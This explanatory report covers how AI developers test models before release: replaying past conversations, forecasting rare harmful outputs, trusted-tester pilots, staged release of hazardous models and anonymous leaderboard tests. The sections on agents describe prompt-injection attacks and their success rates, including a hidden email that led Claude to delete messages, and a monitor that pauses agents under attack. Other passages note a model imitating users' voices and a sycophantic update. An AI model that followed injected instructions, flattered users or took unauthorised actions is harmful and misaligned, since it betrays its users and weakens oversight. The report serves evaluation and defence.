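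Outsiders can therefore use public chats to compare models and to find frequent faults in ordinary conversation. Forecasts of exact rates are harder to trust, particularly for companies other than OpenAI, because outsiders can't check them against those companies' traffic. To run the replay before a release, outsiders also need the provider's permission to use the candidate model.

### Using live requests instead

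A shadow test uses live requests, so stale conversations aren't a problem. It can also run on the real serving system, which would remove much of the mismatch behind OpenAI's largest errors. If the hypothetical company copies 1% of its ten million daily conversations, it will collect 100,000 pairs of old and new replies a day.

Like replay, a shadow test cannot show how users would respond to the candidate. Tool calls are also a problem, because a copied request could send an email twice or delete a real file. The company has to block these calls or simulate their results.

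Replay is easier to repeat than a shadow test, which uses live requests that change from day to day. When the team fixes a fault, it can run the corrected model on the same conversations and see whether the fault has gone. Replay also leaves time to remove personal details from the conversations before the candidate model receives them. It therefore suits the weeks of repairs, with a shadow test as a last check on the version the company means to release.

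### Forecasting behaviour too rare for the sample

Some risks are too rare for replay to measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for estimating some of them from small samples.

The method relies on the fact that a model may refuse a request many times and then comply. The chance that a given request produces the harmful answer is its elicitation probability. Asking once usually yields only a refusal, so the researchers ask many times or read off the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They can then tell a request that almost never works from one that works once in a thousand attempts.

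Jones and colleagues then studied how much more dangerous the worst requests become as the sample grows. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. They found that −log p(n) follows a power law in n, so it shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this curve to the ten highest probabilities in the sample and extended it to larger n.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 works once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10,000. −log p has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases in the number of requests, each cutting it by another third, bring it to 4.1. The worst request in 100,000 should therefore work about once in 60 attempts, although the team has tested only 1,000 requests.

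Small probabilities also add up over many requests. If request i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one across n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If 10,000 people each send a request with a 1 in 10,000 probability, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but without the method, a sample with no failures would give no estimate.

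The method assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones. Attackers look for requests that don't, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when attackers find them. The researchers also did not check forecasts at the scale of a large service, which may handle billions of requests. The team using the method also has to know which behaviour it is looking for.

A team can also sample riskier conversations more often and correct for this when it estimates the overall fault rate. If it samples medical conversations at 50 times their normal rate, it divides the number of faults in them by 50. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of deployment simulation. OpenAI has a related method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth grading.

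### How people respond, and what they ask next

Replay stops before the user's next message, so it misses faults that only that message would reveal. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used models to search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse. Conversations where this happened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour.

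In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a small spreadsheet program to delete selected data, and the model wrote code that deleted whole rows. The mistake was discovered when the user ran the code and reported that all the data was gone. In another conversation, the model ended eight turns in a row with the same offer of further help. A grader who saw only one of those replies would have had no reason to object.

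In OpenAI's early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve its forecasts, but those forecasts covered behaviour that a grader can recognise in a single reply.

Replay also covers only some users and conversations. OpenAI left out business accounts, developers who call its models directly, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had refused to let it use their data. A simulation without attachments could easily miss, for example, a fault in how a model reads long contracts.

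People also adapt their requests to what they think a model can do. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work if a release greatly expanded a model's abilities. If the old assistant could not book flights, few users will have asked it to change a booking, so the replay will contain almost no examples of the new one handling that request.

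## Running trusted-tester and opt-in alpha phases

Old conversations are little help in testing a new chatbot function, such as speaking aloud or clicking buttons on websites, so people have to try it. The first outsiders to do so are usually trusted testers or volunteers in an opt-in alpha. Many trusted testers are red teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

### Setting up the phase

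The team should choose testers according to what it does not yet know about the model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's priorities have changed from model to model. They included natural science and computer security for GPT-4, while experience with misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. The hypothetical company whose model gives shorter answers is worried that they will leave out drug warnings, so its 200 trusted testers should include pharmacists and nurses, some of them working in Portuguese.

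The team also has to choose which version to give testers. An early version without safety training shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by release. A nearly finished version shows the faults that users will encounter.

Before they start, testers need to know what the provider will record, what they may say in public and what could go wrong. Red teamers may have to read disturbing material, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. But testers can't consent for other people, and an agent working in a tester's browser may take screenshots of someone else's messages or send an email to the wrong person. This is another reason to hold back functions whose mistakes are hard to reverse, or at least to make the model ask for confirmation first.

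OpenAI has its red teamers record the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for these judgments. Staff then check whether the behaviour breaks an existing rule or calls for a new one. They turn the most useful prompts into automated tests that the company can run on every later version. Ordinary volunteers are unlikely to record this much detail, so an opt-in alpha needs something easier, such as a button that attaches the conversation to a one-line complaint.

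The team should write down the conditions for widening access before the phase opens. The hypothetical company might require that:

- every serious fault has a fix, and the tester who reported it has tried the fix
- at least 150 of the 200 testers have used the model on five or more days
- staff have read 300 conversations of more than 60 turns
- somebody outside the product team has agreed to the next step

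The conditions about use are there because a test that nobody takes part in will also produce no complaints. Published conditions tend to be much vaguer. OpenAI said it would widen access to its Operator agent once it was confident in the agent's "safety and usability at scale", which left the company to decide what that meant.

Four phases from 2024 and 2025 show how much the arrangements vary:

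| Phase | Who got in | Main restrictions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT advanced voice mode, July 2024 | A small group of Plus subscribers, invited by email | Four preset voices, no singing | Wider access for US Plus and Team subscribers in September 2024 |
| Anthropic's computer use, October 2024 | Developers using Anthropic's programming interface | Mostly advice to developers | Available without a special beta setting in 2026 |
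| OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | US subscribers to the Pro plan | No bank transfers or share trading | Part of ChatGPT from July 2025 |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers from a waiting list | No financial, adult or pirated-content sites | General availability on all paid plans in 2026 |

### Voice: the faults that red teamers heard

Advanced voice mode used GPT-4o to take in and produce speech without separate programs to convert it to text and back. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), external testing ran from early March to late June 2024. It began with ten red teamers who tried single exchanges with unfinished versions. In the last round, 65 people held live conversations with near-final versions in the iPhone app. More than 100 people took part, speaking 45 languages between them.

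One fault was that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues credit red teaming with the discovery. A test that graded only transcripts would have missed it, because the words could be normal. OpenAI trained the model on a few approved voices and added a detector that checks the output and ends the conversation if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, the detector caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4 to 5% of its alarms were false. The model could still imitate users, so they relied on the detector to stop it.

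Other problems were harder to measure. Background noise, echoes and interruptions seemed to weaken the model's safety training, though OpenAI had only anecdotal evidence. Many of its prepared tests used written prompts read aloud by software, without traffic noise or background conversation. Some early testers also talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, saying things such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these cases harmless. But people hired to break a model for a few weeks are a poor sample for studying attachment, and OpenAI wanted longer studies with more varied users.

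VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had planned to start the alpha in late June but postponed it by a month to reach its "bar to launch". Among other things, OpenAI wanted to make the model better at refusing certain content. When the alpha began, VentureBeat found it unclear how the company had picked the subscribers. OpenAI invited them rather than taking applications, so the alpha was not quite opt-in.

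In September OpenAI said it had used lessons from the alpha to improve foreign accents, speed and smoothness (VentureBeat quotes the statement). Red teamers had already noticed the accents. The public evidence suggests that red teamers found the serious faults, while subscribers helped refine the product. Subscribers may have found safety problems too, but a launch announcement would be unlikely to list them.

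ChatGPT's voice mode gained live video in December 2024 (Willison, 2024). In July 2026 OpenAI began replacing advanced voice mode as the default with GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the new model still has a non-native accent in some languages, and users who want video or screen sharing must switch back to the older mode.

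Two years of real use had also given OpenAI better tests. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation made from real voice conversations, chosen because older models had handled similar cases badly. Early red teaming found no need for extra work on voice imitation, so OpenAI concentrated on sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance. In 2024 emotional reliance had shown up as a few odd remarks, but OpenAI now measured it before release. The main GPT-Live model scored 0.82 on emotional reliance in this evaluation, against 0.88 for its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant.

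### Computer use: an open beta and a narrower preview

Anthropic's computer-use feature lets Claude look at screenshots, move a cursor and type. The company released it early to get feedback from developers, according to a statement quoted in Platformer's *The AI agents have arrived*. It scored only 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, though the next-best system scored 7.8%. Anthropic warned that the feature had trouble with scrolling and dragging.

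This was a public beta, so Anthropic did not choose the testers and had to leave many of the precautions to them. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)* advised developers to keep the model away from sensitive data and to get consent from their products' users. The main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's staff had identified this danger before the release. Willison reported that Johann Rehberger, an outside security researcher, then showed publicly that a short, plain instruction on a web page was enough to hijack the model.

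OpenAI was more cautious with Operator, an agent that used its own browser to order groceries or book tables. According to *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent handed control to the user for passwords and payment details, asked before sending an email or placing an order, and refused tasks such as banking transactions. On email sites, it stopped working if the user looked at another page.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from tests before the preview. OpenAI ran a version without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The others included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) estimates that safeguards, mainly requests for confirmation, cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

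Staff from OpenAI's safety, security and product teams also attacked the unprotected model, with instructions to stop it before it did any damage. After OpenAI added its first safeguards, red teamers from 20 countries tried to get around them. They were not supposed to cause real harm, so some built fake websites and mailboxes. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests might not reveal the worst risks, and gave this as a reason for starting with a limited group of users.

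These red teamers were especially useful for improving a monitor that watches the screen and pauses the agent when it detects an attack. After one of their sessions, OpenAI raised the share of attacks that the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. The final test contained 77 attacks, all from red-teaming sessions, and the monitor missed one. This shows that OpenAI could respond quickly to attacks it knew about, but it is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch attacks that nobody had thought of.

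OpenAI changed Operator while the preview was running. In May 2025 it replaced the underlying model with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025), which made four months of experience with the old model only partly relevant. In July the company made Operator part of ChatGPT as "agent mode" and announced that the separate site would close.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents an August 2026 version of the feature that developers can call without a beta setting. When a classifier flags possible prompt injection, Claude now checks whether the instruction came from the user. Developers still have to warn their users and obtain consent.

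### Browser agents: 1,000 volunteers and better attackers

In August 2025 Anthropic began piloting a Chrome extension that lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms using the accounts the user is logged in to. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) invited volunteers who were comfortable with this and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. This was a sensible way to limit harm, but it also excluded many of the people with the most to lose from an attack.

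Before the pilot, Anthropic tested its agent on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude read an email, supposedly from the user's employer, asking for messages to be deleted, and deleted them without checking. New safeguards reduced the success rate to 11.2%, so the agent that the 1,000 volunteers received was still vulnerable to some of these attacks. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as instructions in form fields that people cannot see, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

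Anthropic said it wanted these rates much closer to zero before it widened access. It opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November and to its other paid plans in December. By then it was using a different test, in which an automated attacker got 100 attempts in each situation. Attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against the newest model, Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

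Later results justified this caution. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) reports a harder test in which professional red teamers carried out the attacks. Their attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The rate was higher because the attackers were better, not because the model had got worse since November. The earlier figure had given little indication of how the model would cope with stronger attackers.

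The newer models do much better on the harder test. With current safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic has made the extension generally available on its paid plans. Claude can act without asking for approval at each step because another program checks each action first.

It is unclear how much the 1,000 volunteers contributed to the improvements. Anthropic collects attacks from its own automated systems, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use, but does not say how many came from each. In November, it attributed the improvements to training on simulated web pages, better classifiers and expert attackers. The clearest changes during the pilot were to the product, which gained scheduled tasks and the ability to work across several tabs, so the volunteers may have been more valuable as users than as security testers.

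Google uses the term "trusted tester" for similar phases. In February 2023 it gave trusted testers access to its chatbot Bard, and about six weeks later it opened a public waiting list in the United States and Britain. In December 2024 it gave a small group of trusted testers access to Project Mariner, an experimental browser agent. Mariner could act only in the tab the user had open and asked for confirmation before buying anything. Google has used the label for both a short step before a chatbot's public launch and a longer trial of an agent, so outsiders can learn little from the label alone about how strict a test is.

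### The opt-in alpha that OpenAI promised

In May 2025, after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to add an opt-in alpha phase "in some cases", so that interested users could give direct feedback before a launch.

Such a phase might have helped with that update, but only if OpenAI had treated comments differently from votes. Volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as anyone else and vote for it, but a written comment can explain that the model now agrees with everything. OpenAI had also launched the update despite doubts among its expert testers, so more testers would have helped only if their objections could stop a release, a change OpenAI promised in the same statement.

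The plan named no model, date or number of testers and left OpenAI to decide which cases qualified, so it is difficult for an outsider to judge whether the company has followed it. A 2026 preview of GPT-Live resembled the promised alpha in some ways. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, had access for a few weeks before the release. The model kept interrupting him to laugh at things that were not jokes, apparently including a question about where owls hide before dusk. He reported the problem, which direct feedback is well suited to catch, and as far as he could tell, OpenAI made it less common. But Willison does not say whether he volunteered or OpenAI chose him, and GPT-Live was a new voice model rather than a routine update to ChatGPT's personality. His account does not show whether OpenAI ran the promised alpha for such updates, or what testers found.

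### Why a quiet test proves little

Volunteers differ from later users. They chose to try unfinished software, and those in the Operator and Chrome tests were already paying for expensive subscriptions. They probably know more about what can go wrong and mind it less.

Suppose an agent proposes a wrong action in 5% of tasks and asks for confirmation each time. If volunteers notice four out of five of these mistakes, 1% of tasks end badly. If later users of the same model notice only two out of five, 3% of tasks end badly. OpenAI's estimate that safeguards removed about 90% of the risk from Operator's mistakes has a similar weakness, because confirmation requests only help users who read them.

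Volunteers can also make an update's problems look worse than they are for most users, because enthusiasts hold longer conversations, try stranger things and complain about faults that most people would never encounter. A team can roughly estimate the difference by inviting a random sample of ordinary users alongside the volunteers and comparing the two groups. Some of those invited will decline, so the sample will be imperfect, but it will include people who would never have joined a waiting list.

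Small groups also encounter few attackers. If 1,000 people each let a browser agent read 50 pages a day for 90 days, and one page in a million contains an attack, the group will encounter about 4.5 attacks. If 11.2% of attacks succeed, there is about a 60% chance that the pilot will pass without a successful one. With ten million users, the same agent would encounter 500 attacks a day, and 56 would succeed. The real difference would be larger, since criminals have more reason to write attacks for a product that millions of people use. A provider learns more about security from paying a few dozen skilled attackers than from watching 1,000 cooperative customers.

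Providers have good reason to ask testers to keep unfixed faults confidential. Ahmad and colleagues point out that publishing a new way around a model's safeguards can help people misuse it. But a broad confidentiality agreement can also prevent testers from revealing that the provider ignored their reports. Even without an agreement, testers may keep quiet so that they are invited again, since early access can be valuable to a researcher or a business. Ahmad and colleagues list this unfair advantage among the risks of red teaming. A reasonable agreement would cover specific unfixed faults for a limited time and let testers discuss everything else after release.

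**Deadlines.** If the launch date is fixed, testers can influence the list of known problems but not the decision to launch. OpenAI released the text version of GPT-4o in May 2024 and only afterwards worked with two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, on an additional check for dangerous abilities. Neither found a reason for alarm, but a worrying result would have come too late to stop the release. OpenAI set a better example that summer when it delayed the voice alpha past the date it had announced.

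### Telling a real test from early marketing

Most early-access phases are partly marketing, but they can still be useful. Restricting a preview to an expensive plan helps sell subscriptions, but it also brings in heavy users who will find faults sooner. To judge whether a phase is useful, an outsider needs to look at what the provider does with it.

It is a good sign when a provider publishes results that make its product look bad. Anthropic included the 11.2% figure in the announcement of its Chrome pilot, and Willison (2025) credited it with devoting most of the announcement to security risks. It helps to read the full safety document as well as the announcement. At Operator's launch, OpenAI said the model had recognised all but one of the attacks from an early internal session, in a passage Willison quoted. The system card reports that the model was still susceptible in 23% of 31 test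 scenarios, though after a manual review OpenAI considered only one of these truly concerning.

A reader can also check whether the provider says how many people it admitted and how it chose them. Anthropic gave a number and described the volunteers it wanted, while OpenAI said its voice alpha went to "a small group". If the only testers who speak in public are partner companies with something to sell, their praise is weak evidence. Operator's announcement quotes a senior executive of Instacart, a grocery delivery company that was working with OpenAI on the product. The system card lists the red teamers by name and states that taking part is not an endorsement.

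The best evidence that a provider was prepared to stop a release is a change it would rather not have made, such as a missed launch date, a function it removed or a fault it credits a tester with finding. Better accents and smoother conversation are weaker evidence, because a company would announce them whether or not it had been prepared to stop.

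## Restricting early access when the model is hazardous

A provider may also hold back a model that has no known fault, because it is too good at something attackers want to do. The testers of voice and browser agents were looking for mistakes that the provider could correct before launch. When a capability is hazardous, other people have to fix their own software, or the public has to change how it judges what it reads, and the delay gives them time to do so. The delay has worked if they have made these changes by the time attackers can get a similar model from any source.

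### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. The company knew some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

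Each stage gave everyone a larger model, measured by its number of parameters, or weights:

| 2019 | Version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A report on misuse and a standard agreement for sharing models with researchers |
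| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Four research institutions studied GPT-2 during its staged release. Cornell University found that readers gave the 355-million version's text a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a useful detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

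OpenAI also watched forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that some people discussed misuse, but there was no sign that anyone had written code for it. They seemed to know little about machine learning, and press coverage had probably drawn them in. Skilled groups such as governments were much harder to observe, so OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" applies mainly to amateurs.

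OpenAI had described its approach as "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has repaired it. The digital rights group EFF objected that there was no repair to wait for, because nobody could patch the public's willingness to believe fake news. It also complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics in general. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that developers should consider misuse before publishing.

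By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and larger models were public before November. OpenAI finished the staged release anyway, to give other developers a complete example. The delay probably prevented little misuse, since people able to misuse the model effectively could also have built one. But it gave researchers time to study how convincing the text was and how hard it was to detect, and OpenAI had some of their results before it decided on the last release.

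### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The comparison with computer security fits better when the hazard is hacking, because the people who maintain software can fix its flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The flaws it found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system.

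Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which the company withheld the model from the public and gave it to defenders. The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity with the model by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The update gives no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

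The record is more detailed for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from a count quoted on Openwall (2026), a security site. The September figures come from Garrity's (2026) review for the security firm VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

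| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in Anthropic's ledger, 421 on its dashboard |

Between the two counts, Anthropic found nearly ten new possible flaws for each one that maintainers fixed, even by the dashboard's higher figure. Most of the backlog had not reached maintainers because people first had to reproduce each flaw and check its severity. In May, high- and critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

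Garrity could not reconcile the ledger with the dashboard. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers had also patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. These criticisms weaken the headline numbers, but they do not cover partners' work on their own code. Mozilla could start repairing a flaw the day it was found, so early access was probably most useful to organisations that could also fix their own code.

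In June the research group Epoch AI examined how far Mythos Preview's abilities justified the alarm. Sceptics had noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on several hacking benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice, because Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search. The partners might have found many of the 10,000 flaws by spending as much on an older model.

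### Releasing Fable with a weaker model behind it

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5. Because only a week separated the two announcements, outsiders had good reason to ask for test results showing what had changed.

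The next versions used the same arrangement. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. Fable declines risky requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to a Claude Opus model, while Mythos answers more of them for approved users.

A provider can use misuse classifiers to restrict particular requests instead of the whole model, so most people can use the new version for most things. But the provider then depends on the classifiers to recognise dangerous requests, and a defender testing a flaw may type the same words as an attacker. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models in November because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more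 capable models required.

Defenders can also lose access for reasons unrelated to testing. A US export-control directive suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The timeline on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations when the government lifted the controls. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of the levels.

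OpenAI planned only a few days for the limited first stage of GPT-6 Astra's release in September. A few days gives defenders little time if a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch, so OpenAI was relying mainly on its safeguards. A longer wait might have achieved less than it would have in April, because Fable was already public by September. For approved security work, OpenAI offers specially trained models, while Anthropic relaxes the safeguards on a model that the public also uses.

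### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

A company can also restrict its own researchers' early access. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human involvement or understanding. He recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the shorter period as a sign of commercial pressure.

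Amodei presents the wait mainly as a speed limit, but it also leaves time to check the model for unauthorised actions before it can influence the next model. Anthropic had recently used another internal delay for this purpose, limiting employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Two weeks of tests could still miss a fault that appears only in real work, as OpenAI's tests of its long-running model did. Anthropic would do well to start with a few closely monitored projects after the 14 days.

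The wait would slow progress only modestly, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait applied from now on would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the delay to superintelligence at 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm either one.

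### What can defeat the delay

Restricted access may leave out the people who most need to prepare. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but that doesn't help with software written only for the hospital. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, but as of June it had admitted about 200 organisations. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing their place after an unflattering report.

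However, admitting more people makes leaks more likely. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Glasswing partners use Mythos through hosted services and do not receive the weights, so a similar leak is less likely. But an attacker could still take over a partner's account or steal a list of unfixed flaws.

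That list grows when flaws are found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic has since sped up its reporting, and its dashboard later showed 5,087 reports to maintainers, about twice the September number. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly and warns that these may include false positives, so maintainers who were already overloaded now have to do some of the checking. A provider with limited time should probably start with severe flaws in equipment that owners rarely update, where even a finished patch takes a long time to reach users.

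Restricting access to a hazardous model is useful only until rivals have similar ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. OpenAI's Astra followed in September, about five months after Mythos Preview. Glasswing is a stronger argument for restricted access than GPT-2 because it led to fixes, though nobody has shown how many attacks those fixes prevented.

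### What the provider should publish

Restricting a model makes it hard for outsiders to evaluate it themselves. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected hype partly for this reason. Anthropic's ledger addresses part of this problem by publishing a hash for each flaw, a short code computed from the flaw's details. Others can later check the full description against the hash, which reveals nothing useful in the meantime.

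The provider should also publish:

- the organisations with access, how it chose them, and what would end the restriction
- monthly counts of flaws confirmed, reported and fixed, with the maintainers' severity ratings
- what an older model finds in the same code on the same budget
- any unauthorised use or leak, and how long it took to notice
- the share of reported flaws still open when a comparable model became generally available

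The last figure would be the best indication of whether defenders used their head start. It would not count systems whose owners had not installed the patches, so the provider should also estimate how many of those there are.

If a company delays release to test a model internally, it should publish which tests it ran, what it found and whether any result extended the delay. Outside evaluators can help, but only if they can show their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust.

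## Testing under a codename on public platforms

A company may let strangers use an ordinary model update and hide who made it, because it wants to learn what they think of the answers when they don't know the brand. If a model is hazardous, the company instead chooses who may use it.

The two main venues for such anonymous tests collect different evidence. On Arena, first called Chatbot Arena, visitors enter their own prompts and vote on pairs of answers. OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to models from many companies. Developers there can use a free codenamed model in their own work, and its maker sees how the model performs on real traffic.

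### How votes become a rating

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the platform, explains that Arena rates models using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings. Arena uses it instead of counting wins, which would favour models that happened to be paired with weak opponents. The method finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. Two models can therefore be compared even if they have never been paired, as long as comparisons with other models link them.

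If model A has a lead of d points over model B, the predicted chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). With a lead of 100 points, A should win 64% of the time, and with a lead of 20 points, only 53%. It takes many votes to establish a small lead, because even after 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 10 points.

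Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the rules as they stood on 30 April 2026. Besides the 1,000-vote minimum and the preliminary mark that stays until fresh votes arrive, the main ones for unreleased models are:

- Each model gets its own codename, and the provider may withdraw it before its rating is stable.
- Arena gives the provider the result privately, along with conversations from which software has removed personal data.
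- A provider may test several variants of a model, if Arena has the capacity.
- At least one of the two models in every comparison must be publicly available, and at least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models.

Under these rules, up to 80% of comparisons can include an unreleased model, so a regular visitor has probably tested some. Providers have less freedom with released models, because they can't stop a test once Arena starts it, and Arena publishes the score however bad it is.

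### The best of several variants

Letting providers test several variants and publish only the highest-rated one tends to inflate published ratings. Suppose a provider enters 27 copies of the same model under 27 codenames. Chance will give some copies higher ratings than others, so the highest rating will probably overstate the model's quality.

If the errors are normally distributed, the winner's rating will be too high on average by the standard error multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of copies. For 27 copies that factor is almost exactly 2, so with a standard error of 10 points the average excess is about 20 points.

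| Identical copies tested | Multiplier | Expected excess, if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The excess grows slowly after the first few copies. It shrinks with more votes per copy, because quadrupling the votes halves the standard error.

Fresh votes remove the error because the provider made its choice before anyone cast them. The copy that won the first round through luck is no more likely than the others to be lucky in the second, so a rating based only on new votes is right on average. If Arena pools old and new votes, the excess shrinks more gradually. With 1,200 old votes and 2,400 new ones, a third of it remains, or about 7 points.

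Real variants are not identical, which makes the problem harder. Suppose that 20 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that voting adds a standard error of 10. The winner should score about 50 points above the average variant. About 7 of those points are luck, and the other 43 are a real difference in how much Arena's visitors like the answers. Fresh votes from the same kind of visitor will confirm that difference, but they don't show whether it matters to anyone else, since a variant may win by being more accurate or more flattering.

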